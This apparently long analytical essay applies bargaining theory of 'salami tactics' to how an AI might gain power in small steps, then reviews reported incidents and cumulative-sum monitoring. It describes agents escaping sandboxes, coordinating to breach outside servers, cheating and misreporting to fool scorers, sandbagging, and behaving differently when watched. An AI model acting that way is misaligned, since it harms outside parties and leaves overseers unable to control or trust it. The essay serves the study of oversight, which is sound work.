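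Uncertainty about aims tends to favour the side making small gains. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, models a declining state that can't tell whether a rising one has limited aims, as Britain couldn't with Germany in the 1930s. If the declining state stands firm early, it is stronger than it would be later, but it may fight an unnecessary war. In equilibrium it generally makes a series of concessions. But better information can lead to war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell argues that Britain went to war as it grew more certain that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. An overseer who learned more about an AI's goals might likewise find a reason to act.

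The defender may also be unsure what the taker has just claimed. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a defender who sees only a noisy signal of each claim. Accepting everything would invite larger claims, so the defender has to reject whenever the signal looks bad enough. This makes some conflict unavoidable, even though each side knows what the other wants. In one worked example, the two sides agree 70% of the time, and doubling the variance of the noise cuts this to 38%. If they bargain repeatedly, the defender can deter aggressive claims by setting a limit, as long as the taker can see the same signal. If only the defender sees it, deterrence fails for a wide range of strategies. An overseer with poor logs must therefore either act on some false alarms or tolerate larger claims.

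Fearon's taker also grows stronger only by taking. But an AI can grow stronger when its developer trains a better version, so p(x) can rise while the AI's holdings stay the same. Suppose an AI has stopped taking at holdings of 0.70 under p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x, and an upgrade then adds 0.10 to its chance of resisting shutdown at every level of holdings. The stopping point moves to 0.90, so the AI can start taking again.

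## How far does the comparison with states carry over to an AI?

The company that strengthens an AI by upgrading it is also responsible for keeping it in check. To some extent, the company can choose what the AI wants, test it in private and replace it with a newer version. No state has that kind of power over a rival, and Spain could do none of these things to the United States. The comparison with states therefore has to be checked condition by condition.

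### What an AI could accumulate

Some holdings are much easier to count and recover than others. Access rights, money and computing power leave records, and an administrator can usually withdraw them. Trust and dependence aren't recorded anywhere. After a year of good work, a company may stop checking its agent, and its staff may forget how to do the job. Influence over successor models is the least familiar holding. An AI that helps build its replacement could affect what the replacement learns or how strictly people test it.

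Dependence can grow without any step that a single-action check would notice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI's advice with probability e in each round and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

e(next) = (1 − f)e + b(1 − e)

where b is how strongly a message builds reliance and f is how fast reliance fades. With illustrative values of b = 0.06 and f = 0.02, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 42% of the time after ten rounds and approaches 75% in the long run. A message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person already meant to do, so a check that looks for advice that changes someone's behaviour finds nothing. Following good advice is harmless in itself. Oberman measures the loss by what the person could still secure if the adviser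 turned against them.

### The five conditions applied to an AI

**The responder has a lot to lose.** For an AI, this starts out mostly false and becomes truer with time. Suspending a cloud agent might waste a day, whereas Spain risked its empire. A state can also threaten to hit back, which an office agent can't credibly do. But the company has more to lose from suspending the agent each time it builds another process around it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of its foundation, described a much later stage in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the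 AI, the government or the technology companies.

**A response is unlikely to reverse the gain.** This is less true of AI, because software is easier to restore than territory. The exceptions are data or copies of the AI that have left the company, successors that it has already influenced, and skills that people have lost. Oberman finds that capping an AI adviser's influence limits how much control a person can lose, and that wiping its memory often enough removes its incentive to make the person rely on it. Neither measure recovers what the person has already lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it.

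The comparison with states is closest in how little effort each step takes. The United States needed agents, rebels and militias to take Florida, while an AI can request access in a few seconds. Often it doesn't need to ask, because users offer access to get their work done. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expects AI systems that seek influence to gain it at first "by making themselves useful and looking as innocuous as possible", for example by giving sensible policy advice so that more people consult them.

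**The defender expects few further losses.** An AI probably has an advantage over any state in this respect. *Salami Tactics* notes that leaders in a rivalry tend to overestimate the other side's ambitions, partly because they remember past conflicts and read hostile intent into unwelcome acts. The article's definition of salami tactics even presupposes an enduring rivalry. An engineer who approves a software agent's requests may not know that there is a rival. General alarm about AI only partly makes up for this. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened the Toronto lectures by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". An engineer could agree with that and still see nothing wrong with an agent's request to spend $60 a month on backups.

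**The taker expects large further gains.** An AI could gain much more, since companies keep handing over more work, but it might not be around to benefit. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith points out that an AI seeks power for a later purpose only if it cares about results far enough ahead that it has time to get the power and use it. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes doesn't have that time.

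### Short lives and many copies

The research group EleutherAI estimates that a major model is released about every six months. In the cloud example, the thousandth request arrived after five months, so the company would soon replace the model that made it. The agent's account would keep its access to 400 systems, and the new model would inherit that access whatever its goals were. The United States kept pursuing Florida after Monroe succeeded Madison in 1817 because both presidents wanted it, but a new model may not share the old one's goals.

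A short-lived AI may also have no reason to accumulate small gains. In Oberman's example, an adviser that maximises the user's approval never builds up reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. The exact threshold depends on the example, but the result suggests that a developer could remove the incentive by keeping an AI's horizon short. Running agents for longer with persistent memory tends to strengthen that incentive.

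The small steps could also come from many AIs, since a company may run thousands of copies of one model at once. Carlsmith thinks copies are more likely than unrelated models to share long-term goals, but each copy could instead want power for itself. Copies with different goals might still make a deal. If they share a goal, their gains could add up even though each copy's log showed only small ones. An AI from another company, trained by different methods, would be less likely to join them.

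Copies also help the overseer. A developer can test one copy in thousands of staged situations before release, while no government can rehearse a crisis with a duplicate of its rival. These tests are less informative if the AI recognises them. Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested", and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

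### Would small attempts survive training?

The most serious objection to the comparison is that a developer can retrain an AI it catches taking something. After retraining, the AI may no longer want the thing, or may at least stop trying to take it, whereas a state that fails to take an island usually still wants the island.

Taking many small steps gives the developer many chances to catch one. If each improper step has a 1% chance of detection, the chance that 300 steps all go unnoticed is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Using 300 copies that take one step each doesn't improve the AI's odds, because the developer can retrain the model behind all of them after catching one.

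Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, an undated talk, applies this to an AI that wants high scores in training. It might begin by flattering its users, then exploit weak tests of its code, then falsify logs, then tamper with a server so that nobody can find out what happened. In the most extreme case, AI systems would disempower humanity so that nobody could ever correct the scores. Any lesser misbehaviour is a mistake from the AI's point of view if people eventually notice and mark it down. Christiano therefore doubts that people will see AI systems progress steadily from minor misbehaviour to the most extreme. He thinks they will probably make some early errors and then learn either to behave well or to avoid any misbehaviour that people can still correct. He does not know which of the two lessons training would teach.

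An AI that took the second path would do nothing visibly wrong until it had a chance at something very large. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a closely related possibility, in which an AI performs well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability of this at about 25% for a goal-directed model that was somewhat above human level, understood its own situation, and was trained on long real-world tasks with the standard methods of the time. He called this personal estimate "a rough stab".

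Carlsmith's later essay helps explain why waiting might be the better choice. An AI compares its best option within the rules to its best option outside them, which can fail. Suppose the AI values carrying on as normal at 10, and getting caught at 0 because retraining would erase its goals. A takeover worth 100 is then worth trying if its chance of success is above 10%. A small gain that raises the total from 10 to 12 is worth trying only if the chance is above 83%, because the AI would be risking 10 to gain 2.

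These numbers apply only if the overseer reacts to a small violation as severely as to a large one. If the overseer only takes back the gain and adds a warning, so that getting caught leaves the AI with 9.5, the small step is worth trying at any chance of success above 20%. Mild responses to small violations make salami tactics worthwhile again, but they also give the overseer more small violations to learn from.

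### Why the objection doesn't settle the matter

Training can remove only behaviour that somebody marks as wrong. The request for backup storage broke no rule, so it would earn the agent a good score. *What failure looks like* warns that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. The objection is therefore strong against steps that an overseer would recognise as misbehaviour, but weak against steps the overseer would allow.

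Waiting also has disadvantages. The AI researcher Katja Grace argues in *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024) that an AI with unusual values, too weak to take over the world, would usually do better by spreading those values a little now. Control of 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future, so a slim chance of getting everything isn't obviously better. Grace accepts that AI systems acting this way would be much more visible than ones that wait, and presents the idea as "just a thought". The argument is stronger for models that will soon be replaced, because a model with six months left gains nothing by waiting for a chance in three years, unless it expects its successors to share its goals.

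An AI could also avoid the choice by behaving well while its permitted holdings grow. The second half of *What failure looks like* describes influence-seeking systems that are useful for as long as people could recover from a revolt. Once people have handed over so much that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together, the systems have a reason to stop cooperating. A war or a cyberattack might set off the first failures, and each failure would make others more likely, so people would lose control suddenly even though the systems had gained influence gradually. In Fearon's terms, the AI's share grows peacefully until the AI would probably win a fight. It then fights because it prefers an outright win to further bargaining.

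This seems more plausible than either a long run of brazen small thefts or a single blow from an AI that has gained nothing beforehand. According to the essay, if people do well at "nipping small failures in the bud", they may never see a medium-sized one, so a clean record gives overseers weaker evidence of safety than it appears to. Christiano was more hopeful about laboratory work, where he expected researchers to produce fairly compelling demonstrations of the problem if it was real.

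How far the comparison carries over depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. The 2019 essay assumed years of wide deployment, and said that much faster progress would make events look more like the stereotype of a sudden takeover. Christiano's recent forecasts suggest faster progress. He gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance that a takeover actually happens next year lower, at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These are one person's judgments, but if they are roughly right, an AI might become strong enough to act openly before small steps had achieved much.

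### Losing control to nobody in particular

All of this assumes that an AI has goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI ever sought power. It starts from the claim that economies and states serve people both because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without people. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output, so companies need people as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

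If AI does most of the work, a government no longer needs to tax its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. If the government tried to remedy this by taxing AI profits and supporting everyone from the proceeds, people would rely for their income on a government that no longer depended on them. Culture could similarly drift as AI systems produce more of it.

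Each replacement of a person by an AI would be a slice, and someone would have chosen it for an ordinary reason. A company that held back would lose business to competitors that didn't. Maass's model still describes that company's choice as a defender, but nobody plays the taker, so there is no one to deter or retrain. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough. The first half of *What failure looks like* describes a similar process, in which AI gets very good at improving whatever people can measure. Reported crime falls, for instance, because the system has learned to suppress complaints.

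The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In them, a society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies or redirected them. The expectation of very powerful AI might cause a political rupture before the AI arrived, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

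The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would weaken the institutions people might use to resist. That is a reason to expect opposition to struggle, but they don't estimate how strong the opposition would be. Jedlička doesn't either, and a political backlash could fail or arrive too late.

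### A model of the uncooperative share

EleutherAI's 2026 model falls between the two accounts. It tracks two kinds of AI labour that go into building new AI: cooperative labour, which produces successors that are easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which produces successors that are harder to oversee. Some uncooperative labour comes from systems that reproduce their own tendencies. The rest is "leakage", where well-behaved systems or people accidentally build a successor that behaves badly.

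A stripped-down version shows the main mechanism. Ignore human labour, let both kinds reproduce equally well, and assume that uncooperative labour becomes cooperative once overseers fix it. If L is the fraction of cooperative labour that leaks and s is the fraction of uncooperative labour that overseers find and fix, the uncooperative share u settles where

**u = (1 − s)[L(1 − u) + u]**

With L = 0.10 and s = 0.3, the uncooperative share settles at 19%. Raising s to 0.5 lowers it to 9%. With s = 0, the share reaches 100%, however small the leakage, because nothing leaks back.

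In the full model, the uncooperative share, s, depends on how well monitoring keeps up with evasion. In EleutherAI's central estimate, it starts at 5% and settles near 25%, well above the 10% that the group somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. The share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour in building AI. It would stay just under 10% if leakage were half as large, or if detection and repair were three to six times as effective. No single handover decides the outcome, but some of the simulated failures are fast. In a quarter of the runs that end above 20%, the share passes 20% within about five months of AI labour overtaking human labour.

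The model establishes that accidents and deliberate evasion can reinforce each other. Accidental leakage creates the first systems that evade oversight, and evasion then allows more leakage to survive. But the 25% is not a reliable forecast, because the model treats all misbehaviour as the kind that spreads to successors, which EleutherAI acknowledges is untrue today, and holds leakage and policy constant. The model also becomes less reliable above 10%, where uncooperative systems might start to attack cooperative ones, or a worried company might move its staff from building AI to safety work.

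### How to tell the two accounts apart

A rising uncooperative share would not by itself show whether any AI was pursuing power. It also would not reliably show whether things were heading towards danger, because EleutherAI finds that every safe path in its simulations has a dangerous one with almost the same observed misbehaviour. The group suggests keeping old models and tests, so that researchers can run new tests on old models and learn how much the old tests missed.

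What an AI gains, and when, would be more telling evidence of whether it is pursuing its own goals. If it is, it should tend to gain things that make it harder to correct, such as control over logs or approvals, even where its work doesn't need them. If companies' incentives are responsible, its gains should tend to be ones that save money or are convenient, and people should initiate many of them. An AI with its own goals might also behave differently when it believes nobody is watching, whereas a manager's wish to save money doesn't depend on what the AI believes.

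Dependence has to be measured separately. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment patterns in real use of AI models, cautions that deferring to an AI is not necessarily a problem. Instead of measuring how often staff defer to its agent, a company could take the agent away for a day at regular intervals and record how well they manage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also suggests long-term studies, because people might not notice a gradual loss of control until they had given up their authority.

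The most direct experiment would be to put a different model in the same job. If the holdings keep growing at the same rate, the company's incentives are probably driving the growth. If the growth stops, the old model may have been driving it. The replacement should come from a developer with very different training methods, because Carlsmith warns that models trained in similar ways may be misaligned in similar ways, even at different companies.

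## Do present AI systems behave this way?

To gain power through many small steps, an AI would have to take more than people had granted it, keep the same aim across many sessions, and adapt its behaviour to what others were monitoring. In cases from 2025 and 2026, AIs often overreached, at least one aim persisted after the sessions in which it began, and some AIs made clumsy attempts to satisfy whoever was checking. None of these cases shows an AI combining all three behaviours to gain power slowly for its own purposes.

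### Taking more than people granted

The best-documented overreach happened during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise lasting between 10 and 34 hours, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

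Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It spent most of the run trying to open the accounts it needed to publish a malicious software package, which it meant its fictional target to install. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model attacked neighbouring systems after its own target shut down, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

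Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. By its account, the models overreached but were not carrying out a larger plan, although Anthropic was judging its own models. Mythos 5 overreached repeatedly when Anthropic rebuilt the exercise as a simulation whose only solution lay out of bounds, taking a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

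The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents internet access for a hacking test. In a small number of runs, the agents took "sustained action against real people", AISI reported in August 2026 in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*.

Ordinary users have encountered milder versions of this behavior. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, from August 2026, describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that one user could cancel another's reservation and removed a stranger from the list. The agent was acting on a request each time and had no evident purpose beyond those requests, so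 the case only slightly resembles salami tactics, in that the second step was worse than the first. Nobody knows how many other assistants found a class full and took no further action.

Repeated tests give a better idea of how common such behaviour is. In July 2026 AISI published cheating rates from its hacking exercises, where cheating meant taking a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. Over 475 runs each, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most models didn't admit it when asked afterwards. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

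The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests 20 models on more ordinary jobs. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

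GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last two models clearly cheat habitually. But a shortcut such as deleting a file leaves the agent with nothing more than it had before, so these rates provide little evidence about accumulation.

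Another group of tests by Anthropic comes closer to measuring that. A model in these tests could finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to confine it. Mythos 5 was again the most likely of the models tested to do so, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely to. One would expect this improvement if developers can train models not to make small attempts.

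Agents seem to overreach mostly when they can't finish a task properly. In an AISI hacking exercise that a setup error had made unsolvable, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. Anthropic's internal research model began its attacks only after losing its target. When researchers replayed that moment and offered the model a way to quit without penalty, it quit within four turns every time, which suggests that it didn't want access for its own sake.

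### Keeping one aim across many sessions

An AI's aim can be very hard to change within a single run. Anthropic's researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues doing something largely because it has already been doing it. That can keep an agent pursuing the same aim for hours without any long-range plan.

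It is also hard to predict when such an agent will stop. In replays from the point where the internal research model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each later stretch of ten actions had the same chance, independent of the others, the model would have had about even odds of stopping within 120 actions. If the chances were closely linked, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know how closely they were linked.

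The models' aims were more stable than their understanding of their situation. Long runs contain more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. After the first summary, Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged, when asked, that its actions might affect real systems. After the second, it did so about 40% of the time at first. It kept working on the task throughout. A plan that depended on remembering what overseers had noticed weeks earlier might fail after many summaries, unless the agent kept its own notes.

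Agents at OpenAI left notes that kept a joint effort going for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' behavior in training runs and later in security tests. OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet, but they found that they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and their access then grew.

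| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note on the package server |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights on the package server |
| July 4–8 | Heavy agent traffic crashes the server; OpenAI rebuilds it, unknowingly wiping the message board |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new board and regain internet access |
| July 10 | An agent finds and shares working logins for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
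| July 11–12 | Agents take control of Hugging Face servers |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days to study the period from July 7 to July 13. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the second board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks in a security test called ExploitGym and wanted a general way to fool its automated scorer. They hoped Hugging Face would have clues about the scorer.

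Later agents continued to pursue this aim after earlier ones stopped. The agent that founded the board passed its research to a newcomer with the same task, which succeeded it and assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, because the results would help the group. Copies of a model can therefore pool what they gain, even if each copy's run is short.

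OpenAI also found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the collective. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Of all the behaviour in these cases, this comes closest to accumulating resources for general use.

This was a sustained campaign, but it did not fit salami tactics well. The agents made no effort to keep their steps small, and their traffic brought down the server they depended on. They went unnoticed for so long largely because OpenAI had not run its usual monitors on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The agents' purpose also came from the test. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198,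 out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. The campaign also relied on agents that were still running, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after many runs ended on July 12, including those of all the coordinators METR had identified. But other agents broke into OpenAI's cluster a week later.

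These agents worked under weaker safeguards than customers' agents do. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

The incidents don't show whether an ordinary office agent's permissions or spending would gradually increase over months of routine work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) evaluates a related danger it calls "mis-evolution", in which an agent changes for the worse as it extends its own memory and tools. The little evidence about money suggests that agents look for it more to complete particular tasks than to accumulate it. Mythos 5 looked for money only to get a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When it couldn't get a number, it switched to a free email provider and continued its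 task.

### Fitting behaviour to what others are watching

Models now consider very often whether they are being tested. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, AISI tested whether it pursued the goals its developers intended. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may not believe it or act on it. But AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that help overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

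This makes tests less informative, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested than it does elsewhere. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 overreached less than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests, but the reason is uncertain. Better training may explain the whole improvement, or it may be partly due to the newer models suspecting they were being tested.

Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might be more careful with real systems, in which case the 30% rate is too pessimistic. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

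A model's statements about its situation may not reflect what drives its behavior. At one point in the Mythos 5 replays, researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it continued to act outside the sandbox about 45% of the time. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that it had reached a live public system. Its answers also varied with the audience. It acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time under ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Anthropic regards that effect as small, but it is a direct sign that the model tells its overseers less than it would say elsewhere.

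Present models are not very good at working out what a test measures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an evaluation meant to detect deliberate underperformance. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to game the evaluation, it was completely wrong about what the evaluators were measuring, according to the news site Forkast. The agents at OpenAI made a similar mistake. Most of them already had the correct flag but kept attacking Hugging Face, for no benefit, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed an interest in falsifying their own records, and wherever METR saw them give a reason, it was to fool the scorer, not people.

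To run a slow campaign, an AI would need to understand its overseer much better, since it would have to know roughly where each limit lay. Models may be getting closer to this. By the end of 2025, AISI had found that models could underperform on purpose when prompted to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). AISI had no evidence at that point of models doing so spontaneously, and Apollo's result came only months later.

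### What it means that nobody has documented a patient campaign

METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from test environments or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR also judges it plausible that agents in use at the leading AI companies had both the ability and a motive to launch a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keep running on their own without any human knowing.

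*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Results like this limit how common a behaviour can be. If 300 independent tests find no instances, the true rate is probably below 1% (dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an upper limit with about 95% confidence). But at a rate just under 1%, a company whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day could still have nearly a hundred incidents a day.

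The limit also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. A model might take something it shouldn't in 10% of scenarios when it suspected nothing, but never when it suspected a test. If it never suspected a test, it would have almost no chance of passing 300 of them. If it suspected one 96% of the time, it would misbehave in only 0.4% of scenarios and have about a 30% chance of passing all 300. A perfect record would then be only about three times as likely from a well-behaved model as from this one. Real models may not react to suspicion so consistently, so this example illustrates how much suspicion can weaken the evidence from tests but doesn't estimate its effect on these ones.

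Records from real use avoid some of this problem, but only if someone searches them for the right thing. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, most of them from tests and training, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence against many more break-ins of this kind, but very weak evidence about slow accumulation through permitted channels, because such a scan would not flag the cloud agent's thousand small requests.

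## What can a monitor that adds up evidence catch?

Each of the cloud agent's thousand requests looks ordinary when checked on its own. A monitor that keeps a running total might still detect the pattern, because a slight bias in one direction adds up while random variation mostly cancels out. Factories have used this idea since the 1950s to find machines that have drifted out of adjustment, and nuclear inspectors use the same test to detect material disappearing a little at a time. The theory gives a fairly precise estimate of how much an AI could take before triggering the alarm, but it depends on assumptions that often fail for AI agents.

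### Scores, noise and two kinds of error

A monitor gives every action a suspicion score. Scores vary randomly even among honest actions, and statisticians call this variation noise. For example, a storage request at three in the morning may score a little high even though the engineer who made it was only working late.

The operator first records a baseline, which is a stretch of behaviour that people have checked. The baseline gives an average score and a standard deviation, which measures how much scores typically differ from the average. The monitor then expresses each later score as a number of standard deviations above or below the baseline average. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, about one honest action in 740 scores above 3.

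When an AI begins to take things it shouldn't, its average score may rise by some amount m, called the shift. A shift of 0.5 is hard to see in any single score, because the noise is typically twice as large.

A monitor can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or raise a justified alarm late. The detection delay is the number of actions after a change before the monitor raises an alarm. A lower alarm threshold shortens this delay but causes more false alarms, so a fair comparison between monitors has to include both the delay and the false alarm rate.

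### Page's cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the best-known method in 1954, according to a reference entry from EPFL, the Swiss technical university. After each action, the monitor updates a single number:

**S = max(0, previous S + score − k)**

The monitor raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a threshold h. It subtracts a fixed allowance k from each score so that honest actions, whose scores average zero, lower the sum on average. Here is the calculation for ten scores, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

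| Action | Score | Score − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 6.0 (alarm) |

No score here goes above 2.1, so a check that reacts only to scores above 3 would not have triggered. The sum was last at zero after action 2, which suggests that the change began with action 3. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which applies Page's sum to language model prompts, describes this as the standard way to date a change.

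The floor at zero prevents an AI from building up credit through honest actions. Without it, a thousand honest actions would take S to about −500, and if the AI then began to misbehave, S would have to rise all the way back before the alarm could sound. With the floor, S is the largest total over any run of actions that ends with the latest one, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets out. Nobody therefore has to specify in advance when the misbehavior starts.

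The best k for a shift of m is m/2, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

### Comparison with a single-action check

JMP, a maker of statistics software, publishes the average number of actions before an alarm for two kinds of monitor. One checks each action separately against a limit of three standard deviations, and the other keeps a cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5. When there is no shift, every alarm is false.

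| Shift, in standard deviations | Single-action check | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of 0.5 standard deviations about four times as fast as the single-action check, and it raises fewer false alarms. At ten requests per working day, the cloud company would detect the shift in about four days with the sum and about three weeks with the single-action check. The single-action check is slightly faster at detecting a sudden jump of three standard deviations, taking 2 actions against about 2.6 for the sum, so it makes sense to run both.

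These figures can be checked with simple arithmetic. As SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains, noise alone takes a score more than three standard deviations from the average 0.27% of the time, which is one false alarm every 370 scores on average (1/0.0027). A shift of 0.5 standard deviations raises that chance to 0.644%, or one in 155. When the shift equals k, a standard approximation for the average number of scores before the sum triggers an alarm is (h + 1.17)², which gives 38.

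These figures are for monitors that react to unusually low scores as well as high ones. An overseer who checked only for high scores would see about half as many false alarms, roughly one per 740 actions for the single-action check and one per 930 for the sum, with almost the same delays. Results also vary a lot around these averages. In a SigmaXL simulation of a sum set to average 370 actions between false alarms, half of the gaps were shorter than 255.

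At one false alarm per 930 actions, a thousand agents making ten requests a day each would set off about 11 false alarms daily. The company could raise the threshold, h. Doubling it to 10 would stretch the gap between false alarms to about 140,000 actions, or two weeks. The delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation would only double, from 10 actions to 20. The company can therefore make false alarms rare with fairly little added delay, at least for shifts large enough to push the sum up.

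OpenAI's monitor has rarely raised alerts. According to IT Brief UK, it reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many caused by staff deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level. A small team can investigate that many alerts, which average about seven a day.

### The most an AI could take

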